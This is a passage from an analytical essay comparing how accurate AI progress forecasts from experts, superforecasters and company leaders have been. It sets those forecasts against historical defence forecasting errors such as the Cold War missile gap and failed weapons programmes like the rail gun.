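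Wording mattered more than any plausible incentive. When the same survey asked when machines could automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. A machine that can do every task in an occupation can presumably do the occupation, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. A reader who compares one group's answer about tasks with another's answer about occupations could mistake the effect of wording for evidence of different incentives.

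The survey may also have produced the largest miss on record. Its median respondent expected AI to solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that AI had solved one of these $1 million prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Nobody has yet formally validated the proof, and Todd says that could take several years. If the proof holds, the median forecast was 28 years too late. Otherwise the forecast remains unresolved, although Todd also points to hundreds of lesser open problems that AI reportedly solved by October.

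Later forecasters expected this sooner but disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 30 percent or less. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", so in this case a well-known sceptic may have been further off than a technology executive.

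### Why Bio Anchors put AI around 2050

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, compared the computation needed to train transformative AI with the growth in developers' effective computation, which rises when developers buy more computing power or when better algorithms let them do more with what they have.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, but not on algorithms. She assumed that they improved by about 30 percent a year, but later estimates put the figure at about 200 percent, so that each unit of computation does three times as much work every year. Small differences in growth compound. Suppose developers need a trillion times more effective computation and their actual computing power grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms improve by 30 percent, effective computation grows 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7-fold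 a year, and the wait is

ln(10¹²) / ln(4.7) ≈ 18 years.

If algorithms improve by 200 percent, it grows 10.8-fold a year and the wait falls to under 12 years.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower, because nobody could yet optimise for that goal directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

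People who infer motives from this error can argue in either direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* collects a discussion in which one reader said they had long thought that people forecast AGI too early because they hope to live to see it, but had decided that the bias in Cotra's case ran the other way.

Transformative AI has not arrived, so no one can yet say whether Cotra's forecast is too early or too late. Astral Codex Ten calls it twenty years too late by comparing it with what forecasters now expect. If current forecasts are too early, part of that gap is their error.

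### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

People with short timelines were much more accurate about benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media, to forecast the year ahead. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (88 percent against an actual 80.9), and underestimated it on Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62 against 82).

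Correcting forecasts for incentives can make them less accurate. Many respondents lowered their Cybench forecasts because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, which would bring more scrutiny. This seems to be one reason the forecasts were too low. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be chance.

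Even this group badly underestimated revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. However, tripling the correct figure would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

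Cotra, who came third in the survey, had forecast about $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what people usually expect. She then forecast $110 billion for the same three companies in December 2026. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected from those two by the end of the year. Todd's own forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which may be an overcorrection.

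"AI 2027" underestimated AI revenue but overestimated the overall speed of progress. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By its authors' own grading, which Todd cites, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. If that pace had held from the start, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 27 to 34 months, so the forecast would be three to ten months too early. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. However, the grading is a self-assessment, and it averages many predictions, so the result depends on how much weight each one gets.

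Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. At the start of 2026, they put fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. By November he said that the explosion in AI capabilities would come in 2027 "after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A constant wish to defend the 2027 date would not explain why he first moved away from it.

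Money doesn't explain the dates he forecasts well either. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose about $2 million in shares so that he could criticise the company, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Concern for his reputation could influence his dates more, because the public now associates him with 2027.

### What company leaders and famous researchers predicted

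Company leaders seldom answer the questions that panels answer, so outsiders have to score whatever they say. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven claims and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The other two misses were Amodei's forecast about code and a 2016 forecast about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

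The only correct forecast was an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had bet on it against the safety researcher Paul Christiano, but the bet shows only that he thought it more likely than Christiano did. Someone who gives an event a 20 percent chance can sensibly bet on it at good odds, so the site may be crediting him with a forecast he never made.

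Redwood Research's estimate of Amodei's error covered only code at Anthropic. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* estimated that, after the six months had passed, AI generated about 40 percent of code overall and 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into use.

A more important forecast is still open. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel laureates in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. This was earlier and firmer than the two to four years Amodei gave the CFR audience that month. The two periods nearly meet and the definitions differ slightly, so this is weak evidence that the forecast was tailored to its audience. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identified no other AI company with an official date and was sceptical of this one. If the date passes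 without powerful AI, Anthropic will find the miss hard to explain away because the forecast was official.

### Jobs, growth and practical work

Forecasts of fast progress were less accurate when they concerned AI's effects outside tests. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. His advice about training was wrong, since the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and hospitals were short of them. The AI Forecast Ledger also marks his whole claim as missed because of the headcount, but headcount does not measure whether software reads scans better than people do, since hospitals may keep radiologists for legal reasons or for their other work.

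In a longer-running example, Musk said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous within about a year. He has an obvious stake in that forecast, and he kept repeating it after missing earlier deadlines.

Office work posed a similar problem in 2025. Companies trained models to reason on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that many people hoped this skill would carry over to practical tasks, but the models did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. This may be why Altman's forecast failed although models were improving quickly. The AI Digest's respondents also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did.

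Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now. Some forecasts of AI use were too low. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Revenue, an indirect measure of use, also grew faster than nearly everyone expected. The delay seems to come after people start paying for AI, when firms have to reorganise work around it before it can replace staff or raise output.

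A 2026 study led by the economist Ezra Karger questioned 69 economists, 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a post in the investor's newsletter Klement on Investing, reports that only the AI specialists thought rapid AI progress would raise American growth above 4 percent a year, and attributes this partly to "talking your own book". But the study grouped the industry and policy specialists together, and the policy specialists, who made up nearly half the group, had no obvious product to promote.

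### Does error grow with stake?

The table lists the forecasts with the clearest dates, starting with those from forecasters who had the least to gain from fast AI progress. A positive signed error means the forecast was too late.

| Forecaster and stake | Forecast | Made | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: mainly their record for accuracy | 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 | Positive, size unclear |
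| Tournament experts: careers in the field | 8.6% chance of the same | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 | Positive, size unclear |
| Panel experts: mixed | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by end of 2030 | Late 2025 | Reached around the turn of 2026 | About +5 years |
| Published researchers: careers in AI, mostly outside the top companies | Major unsolved maths problem around 2054 | December 2024 | Claimed in September 2026, unverified | +28 years if the proof holds |
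| Cotra: worked for a funder of AI safety | Transformative AI around 2050 | 2020 | Not yet | None yet |
| AI Digest respondents: many early in AI careers | $16bn revenue at end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | $30.4bn | Positive, size unclear |
| "AI 2027" authors: reputation | Events of the whole scenario | April 2025 | 70–90% of predicted pace, by their own grading | −3 to −10 months for events two years out |
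| Hinton: a career built on deep learning | AI better than radiologists by 2021 | 2016 | More radiologists; ability not scored | Negative for jobs, unclear for ability |
| Altman: runs an AI company | Agents join the workforce in 2025 | January 2025 | Graded as missed | Negative, size unclear |
| Amodei: founder and shareholder | AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months | March 2025 | Disputed | −4.5 to −10.5 months, on Redwood Research's estimate |
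| Musk: owns an AI company | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | 2024 | Not by September 2026 | At least 8 months too early |

Forecasters with little to gain mostly expected AI progress later than it came, and company leaders expected it too early, as incentive bias would suggest. Those with more at stake did not make larger errors, since the leaders missed by months and the panels by years. But the leaders were forecasting only months ahead, which limits how wrong they could be by now. Redwood Research estimates that Amodei's milestone would take two to three times as long as he said, which is a large error for such a short forecast.

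The questions also differ. Almost all the forecasts in the table that put progress too late concern test scores, mathematics or revenue, while the company leaders' forecasts that put it too early concern how much work AI would do or how it would compare with people in general. The table might look different if every group had answered every question. Only the tournament's two groups answered identical questions, and neither had much money at stake.

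The tournament's climate questions help test whether experts forecast AI more accurately because they knew more or because they tended to expect fast progress. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and this made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. If experts were closer on AI only because they knew more, they should have been closer here as well. Two questions are too few to settle this, but the results fit AI Impacts' theory that optimists are more likely to enter a field. Such optimism would have made experts more accurate on AI,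 where progress sped up, and less accurate on climate technology, where it fell short of forecasts.

Individuals often don't fit the pattern. One founder of Mechanize expected AGI in 30 to 40 years while starting a company to automate work, and Kokotajlo risked a fortune and still forecast early dates. Superforecasters also have a stake, because AI now competes with them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI forecasts were about as accurate as those of superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that people still led the overall rankings and that the harder long-range questions had not yet been resolved. Superforecasters might underrate AI today because of this competition, but it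 can hardly explain their 2022 forecasts.

### Other explanations for the ranking

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal measurements, so their forecasts could be earlier and more accurate than outsiders' without any bias. In November 2026 METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying the evidence could help competitors. According to Mother Jones, critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the company's confidence comes from information they cannot see.

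The report nevertheless led many people to shorten their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought they should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. If he is right, some outsiders were late because they discounted the companies' accounts too heavily as self-interested. He also thought some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than as a real possibility.

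A single acceleration also moved many questions at once. Someone who missed it would have been too slow on mathematics, programming and revenue, and a list of ten such misses would look like ten pieces of evidence. If n errors are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's average lean as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. The forecasters who did best may have understood AI better, or they may have been people who always expect fast progress and met a period that suited them. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises a large expert review which concluded that few people five years ago had predicted where AI would be today.

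Graders' choices of which forecasts to assess also affect the results. A website that looks for the loudest predictions will find bold ones, and company leaders' bold predictions mostly give dates that are too early. Todd chose a different set and found the leaders nearly right. His advice to stretch their six months to between six and eighteen is an informal judgement, since he did not score them on a fixed list of questions. The mathematics forecast stands out because its milestone may have arrived decades before the predicted date, while other forecasts by published researchers are still open. For example, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one.

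Vague claims mostly cannot be scored. An AI agent could "join the workforce" by handling one customer's complaint or by replacing an employee, so a speaker can claim success under the easier reading while a critic declares failure under the harder one. Panels write their definitions in advance, which makes their mistakes easier to see. Leaders' records are therefore less certain than the panels', but this does not show whether they are better or worse.

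The record from roughly 2022 to 2026 therefore supports ranking the groups by accuracy on benchmarks, with people who already expected rapid progress first, experts second, and superforecasters, who expected the slowest progress, third. In a small number of selected claims, company leaders expected the use of AI to spread faster than it did. This record doesn't show how the groups would compare if progress slowed, so anyone who gives more weight to the groups that were recently most accurate is also assuming that the acceleration will continue. The tournament's next set of questions closes in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and experts a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

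## What defence organisations got wrong about arms races and short wars

American forecasts of Soviet missiles around 1960 show how groups with different stakes answered the same question, a comparison that is mostly unavailable for AI forecasts. The Air Force, the Army, the Navy and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) all estimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would soon have on launchers. Satellite photographs then showed that all four estimates were far too high.

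### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik. Many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which Soviet ICBMs would greatly outnumber their own. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by claiming in 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, recounts that the CIA had no well-placed agent in the missile programme for most of the 1950s, and that its U-2 spy planes did not photograph most of the areas where the missiles might have been.

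American agencies combined their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, where an agency that disagreed could record its own view. In the February 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 140 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, the bottom of a joint range of 140 to 200. The agencies revised their forecasts that August in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and again in September 1961 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The table also draws on the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and on later counts of actual launchers reprinted in Bird and Bird's volume.

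| Forecast for | Made | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | February 1960 | About 140 | 140–200 (joint range) | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | February 1960 | 350–450 (joint range) | 350–450 (joint range) | 640 | 91 |
| Mid-1963 | August 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| Mid-1963 | September 1961 | 75–125 (joint range) | 75–125 (joint range) | 250 | 91 |

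The forecasts were also wrong about timing. In February 1960, the joint estimate and the Air Force's estimate both predicted that the Soviet Union would have 35 launchers by the middle of that year. It had 38 in mid-1962, so the prediction was about two years too early.

The agencies disagreed most after they had searched for the missiles and failed to find them. In early 1960 a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range, and rated four other sites "possible" and none "probable". Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, worked out that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left noticeable signs. The Army and Navy cut their forecast for mid-1961 from about 140 to 50. In a footnote to the August estimate, the Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that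 dismissing it led to unrealistically high numbers. The Air Force concluded that the search was missing the missiles, and raised its forecasts from 185 to 200 for mid-1961 and from 640 to 700 for mid-1963. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, recalled that the agencies had not disagreed so widely at first (*Interview with Howard Stoertz*, War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986).

The Air Force had reason to discount the search, because its intelligence chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to force their will on the United States or destroy it. The other agencies thought Soviet leaders might settle for less. Someone who is sure that an enemy is building hundreds of missiles will take a photograph showing none as evidence that they are well hidden. The Air Force's response is consistent with motivated reasoning but does not prove it.

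Satellites settled the question of how many missile launchers the Soviets had. The first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By May 1961 the CIA had cut its estimate for mid-1961 from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100, and it conceded in its briefing notes that a strict reading of the evidence could give fewer than 50. The joint estimate that September put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, and its forecast for mid-1963 proved accurate. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and expected 250 by mid-1963.

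### What each agency stood to gain

The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, so it would have received much of the money spent on closing a bomber or missile gap. The Army and Navy competed with it for the defence budget. Bird and Bird write that the services were convinced the projections would affect their shares of that budget, and that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit.

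The organisations with more at stake therefore gave higher forecasts, but it is less clear which forecast would have served the Navy's interests. The Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and a Soviet force large enough to destroy bomber bases would have strengthened the case for hiding missiles at sea. If the Navy had given the highest forecast, critics could have attributed that to its budget just as easily.

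The estimated size of the bias depends on which agency is treated as neutral. In August 1960, the Air Force's forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was 196 too high, the CIA's was 146 too high, and the Army and Navy's was 46 too high. If the CIA was neutral, the Air Force's institutional interest explains at most 50 of the 196 excess launchers, or about a quarter. If the Army and Navy were neutral, it could explain 150, or about three-quarters. Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times the true number, and budget rivalry can't explain an error that all the rivals made. None of them foresaw that Soviet planners would build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

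The CIA had interests too. Correcting the missile estimates helped it win a larger role in military intelligence, which government directives had left mostly to the services. The CIA also published Bird and Bird's volume, and both editors had been CIA analysts, so their account of the Air Force's motives comes from one side of the dispute.

Opposition politicians also gained from the gap, because it made President Eisenhower look complacent. When Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told senators in January 1960 that the Soviet programme was moving at a measured pace, they questioned him until after half past five. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, demanded to know why the agency had changed its "yardstick" for measuring the threat. Critics can evidently punish a forecaster for caution as well as for a false alarm. In response, Dulles intensified the search for Soviet missiles, and the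 CIA's next forecast was still more than thirty times too high.

The Air Force's dissent of September 1961 is evidence against strategic misrepresentation. Its officers kept to a high estimate of Soviet missiles after satellites had begun to photograph the launch sites. An officer who knew the estimate was false would have had good reason to abandon it by then.

### Forecasts that were too low

In other years American officials underestimated Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but in July the CIA had still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. That estimate was almost four years too late, an error in the opposite direction from the missile gap.

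The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that underestimates were the more lasting problem. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he took 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. The forecasts were systematically too low. His second article (1974) explains that he excluded the easy cases by counting only forecasts that went beyond deployments the Soviet Union had visibly started.

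Wohlstetter also found that during the missile gap, Americans overestimated the number of ICBMs that could reach them but underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. By his reckoning, the two errors roughly cancelled out for 1963. The intelligence estimates show the same tendency to underestimate shorter-range missiles. In August 1960 the agencies expected launchers for medium-range missiles to level off at 250, but a year later they expected 350 to 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers by 1962 or 1963. Wohlstetter blamed the ethnocentrism of American analysts, who had assumed that the Soviet Union would give priority to threatening America.

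The later underestimates may have been partly a reaction to the missile gap. Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary for much of the 1960s, concluded from it that America tends to prepare for larger threats than the ones that appear. His department had just embarrassed itself with high numbers, so it had reason to prefer lower ones. The later forecasts also came from civilian secretaries, who had to fit the services' requests into one budget, whereas the Air Force's estimates came from a service making requests. Both explanations are plausible, but Wohlstetter's comparison cannot test them.

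A larger threat does not always bring a military programme more money, either. McNamara argued against a full missile defence because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it, so a higher forecast of Soviet missiles would have weakened the case for it. According to Wohlstetter, an advisory study in the early 1950s underestimated how much ICBMs and hydrogen bombs would matter, which made an ambitious programme look worthwhile when an accurate forecast might have made it look futile. Predicting the direction of a bias therefore requires knowing which programme the forecaster is promoting.

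People who feared the arms race also made exaggerated forecasts. In a 1958 study, the National Planning Association supposed that the Soviet Union might need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then build half a million to destroy those. Wohlstetter pointed out that half a million missiles would have cost more than the American economy produced in a year. Governments have other uses for money, so they stop responding long before that point. American spending on strategic weapons fell after 1961.

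Wohlstetter's conclusions suited his politics. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, writes that Wohlstetter set out to undermine the 1972 arms-control agreement with the Soviet Union. Warnke's grandfather, the former defence official Paul C. Warnke, replied to Wohlstetter in 1975 without disputing his figures. He compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill" and thought that a lead in numbers had no military or political use. More recently, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) built on Wohlstetter's work to dispute the claim that American weapons programmes provoke Soviet or Russian ones. Supporters of arms control tend to cite the missile gap, while supporters of larger forces tend to cite the decade after it. A reader who sees only one of these examples will get a false idea of which way such forecasts usually err.

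### The expectation of a short war

Forecasters often expect a new technology to decide a war quickly. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon warns that a lead in AI could revive this expectation. He argues that wars often begin when an aggressor believes it has found a way to win quickly, often through technology it adopted before its enemy. AI may be especially tempting because it could speed up attacks and help disable an enemy's command system, which might make killing or isolating the enemy's leaders look like a quick way to win.

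O'Hanlon's examples run from 1914, when Germany relied on its railways and industry to defeat France quickly, to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They also include air power theorists who thought bombing would soon terrify civilians into surrender. He concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen, but says a partial advantage in AI will not make them predictable.

Some forecasts of a short war begin as plans for one. *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War*, by the American naval officer Ryan Easterday in The Strategy Bridge, gives an example from before the First World War. German planners knew that Germany would probably lose a long war against several larger enemies, so they designed a short one. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the general staff, correctly predicted a long and exhausting struggle. But the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, took the plan's timetable as a forecast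 and expected the war to last three or four months. Outsiders can make the same mistake when researchers plan for an early arrival of AI.

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, is a clearer case of a forecaster keeping quiet. He planned the attack to make the United States accept Japanese control of the western Pacific, but he expected the Americans to fight on, and he opposed the war. He thought it his duty to keep his doubts to himself and improve the odds, so his plan would have made him seem more optimistic than he was.

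Easterday concludes that quick and decisive victories are the exception, but he supports this with selected cases, as does O'Hanlon. However, Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, Israel won the 1967 war in six days, and the ground war that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 took 100 hours. A fair test would compare how long every war lasted with how long each side had expected it to last, because a two-year war would not surprise a government that had expected three years.

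Even a complete list of wars would make leaders look more biased than they are. Suppose that five governments each consider a war that would last 12 months. Their advisers' estimates are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, which average 12, so the advisers as a group have no bias. If only the governments that expect less than 10 months attack, the average forecast for the two wars that begin is six months, half their actual length. The governments that expected longer wars stay at peace, so historians of war have little reason to study them.

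Experiments suggest that such selection occurs. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* describes simulated war games in which overconfident players were more likely to attack because they were more likely to think they would win. The article applies this to AI and other new technologies. If two rivals each believe their technology is superior, at least one is wrong, and both may be willing to fight.

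### Do such biases favour hawks?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in "Why Hawks Win" that common biases make leaders too receptive to advisers who favour war. People exaggerate their enemies' hostility and their own control over events, and expect easy victories. Kahneman and Renshon cited the leaders of 1914 and the Washington residents who treated the first major battle of the American Civil War as a social outing.

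*Optimism in War*, an article in the history magazine American Heritage, responds to Kahneman and Renshon with cases of military pessimism. Soon after that first battle, the Union general George McClellan repeatedly overestimated the Confederate army, which arguably prolonged the war. British and French generals underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939, and politicians were eager to listen to them. Kahneman and Renshon had acknowledged that the hawks were right about Hitler, but the article argues that they gave too little weight to an error that contributed to about 50 million deaths. It also disputes the assumption that accurate forecasts lead to better decisions, because Northern leaders might have let the South keep slavery if they had foreseen how destructive the Civil War would be.

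These exceptions show that leaders aren't always too optimistic, but Kahneman and Renshon were describing a tendency, and a few counterexamples can't show how common it is. The reply's most useful case is Iraq. Many people overestimated the losses American and allied forces would suffer in defeating the Iraqi army in 1991 and 2003. Before the 2003 war, American leaders also underestimated how hard it would be to build a decent state afterwards. One group of forecasters can therefore be too pessimistic about what a technology will do and too optimistic about what will follow. Recent AI forecasts show a similar split between test scores and practical work.

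### Why weapons programmes promise too much

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) gives the fullest account of how defence institutions produce optimistic forecasts. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, starts with the manager of a weapons programme, whose first concern is that the programme survive. A cancelled programme can never prove its worth, and other programmes are competing for its money, so the manager has little reason to be candid about its problems. Lin thinks outsiders cannot tell whether a manager is deliberately misrepresenting the programme's prospects or sincerely explaining away each bad result, and that the effect on the institution may be the same.

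Competition between the armed services adds to the pressure. The political scientist Samuel Huntington observed that the services compete more bitterly when there is less money to share. In peacetime, a budget cut is a more immediate danger to them than defeat in battle. Politicians also have reason to be optimistic about a programme when it would create jobs in their districts.

The third influence in Lin's account is the American military's "can-do" ethos of putting the mission first and never accepting defeat. This attitude helps in combat but makes it harder to say that a machine won't work. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. A review by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that managers felt they had to stay positive rather than dwell on problems. In the 1980s, the Strategic Defense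 Initiative was meant to shield the whole country from nuclear missiles. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said the goal was so desirable that "we can and will find solutions" to any problems. The programme cost tens of billions of dollars and deployed no defensive weapons.

The Navy's rail gun is a smaller example. It used electromagnetic force instead of explosives to fire a projectile, and its developers hoped for a range of more than 200 nautical miles. Officials in the Navy's research office called it revolutionary and transformational, and an executive at the arms company BAE Systems expected it to "revolutionize naval warfare". Test guns fired projectiles at more than five times the speed of sound, but the barrels wore out quickly, the rate of fire was slow, and ships could not supply enough electricity. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021 after spending about $500 million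 over fifteen years.

Most of the enthusiasm Lin quotes came from people who worked on the rail gun or stood to sell it, as we would expect if incentives biased forecasts. But selection bias or better knowledge could also explain it. Comparing early forecasts from rail-gun staff with those of equally expert engineers on unrelated projects would help separate these explanations. Lin recommends independent reviews and fixed points at which officials decide whether to continue. He also accepts that nobody would develop a new weapon without some optimism, so a record with no failed programmes would probably mean the military was trying too little.

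### The fallacy of the last move

The physicist and weapons adviser Herbert York coined the phrase "fallacy of the last move" for the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent, decisive advantage. Even a weapon that works as promised can fail to bring that advantage, because rivals copy it, find a defence against it or build something else.

Lin's main example is the multiple-warhead missile, which the United States deployed in the early 1970s. Each missile could strike several widely separated targets. American policymakers saw this as a decisive answer to the growing Soviet missile force and to Soviet missile defences, and assumed that for a generation nobody would match America's skill in making small warheads. The Soviet Union soon developed its own multiple-warhead missiles. Because these could lift more weight, each could carry more warheads than an American one.

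The result left both countries less secure. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos and needs two warheads to destroy one of the other's silos. With one warhead per missile, destroying the other side's force would take 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With ten warheads per missile, it would take only 200. Each side would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, before the other side could destroy its missiles.

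The United States correctly forecast what the weapon could do but was wrong about how long its lead would last. Lin attributes this error partly to motivated reasoning. Policymakers wanted to believe that the Soviet Union could not catch up, and the belief spared them from thinking through a long series of moves and countermoves.

In the missile gap, the Air Force overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build missiles. Policymakers later underestimated how quickly it could copy multiple warheads. These errors were opposite, but both made American weapons look more worth buying, the first by making them seem urgent and the second by making their benefits seem lasting. Researchers could look for this pattern in AI by comparing what a company or ministry says about a competitor's present speed with what it says about that competitor's ability to catch up later. The history of missiles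 cannot settle whether superintelligence could produce a lead that no rival would have time to answer.

### AI and the new defence companies

A newer group of defence companies says it has escaped these incentives. Traditional contractors often work on cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays their costs plus a profit, so a delay need not hurt them. The start-ups say they invest private money first, sell ready-to-use products, and improve them through software updates within weeks. They point to Ukraine, where cheap reconnaissance drones have helped inexpensive weapons find their targets.

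Lin treats these claims as promising but unproven. Software is cheaper to change than a ship or a gun barrel, so the promise of rapid improvement is more credible for AI than it was for the rail gun. But the military still has to test and certify new systems and protect secret information, which slows updates. Critics say Ukraine's successes also depended on Western intelligence, steady supplies and experienced operators. Start-ups also have their own reason to exaggerate, since they have to convince private investors before the military buys a product.

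Lin lists several successful military uses of AI. One system processes images from early-warning satellites so that they detect fainter missiles sooner and track them for longer. Another, on a fighter aircraft, identifies radar threats faster and more accurately than older equipment. A third helps officials search thousands of policy documents, and a fourth monitors more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which parts will fail. These achievements are useful but modest compared with senior officials' claims about AI. One American general compared the present period to the nuclear arms race and perhaps the Industrial Revolution.

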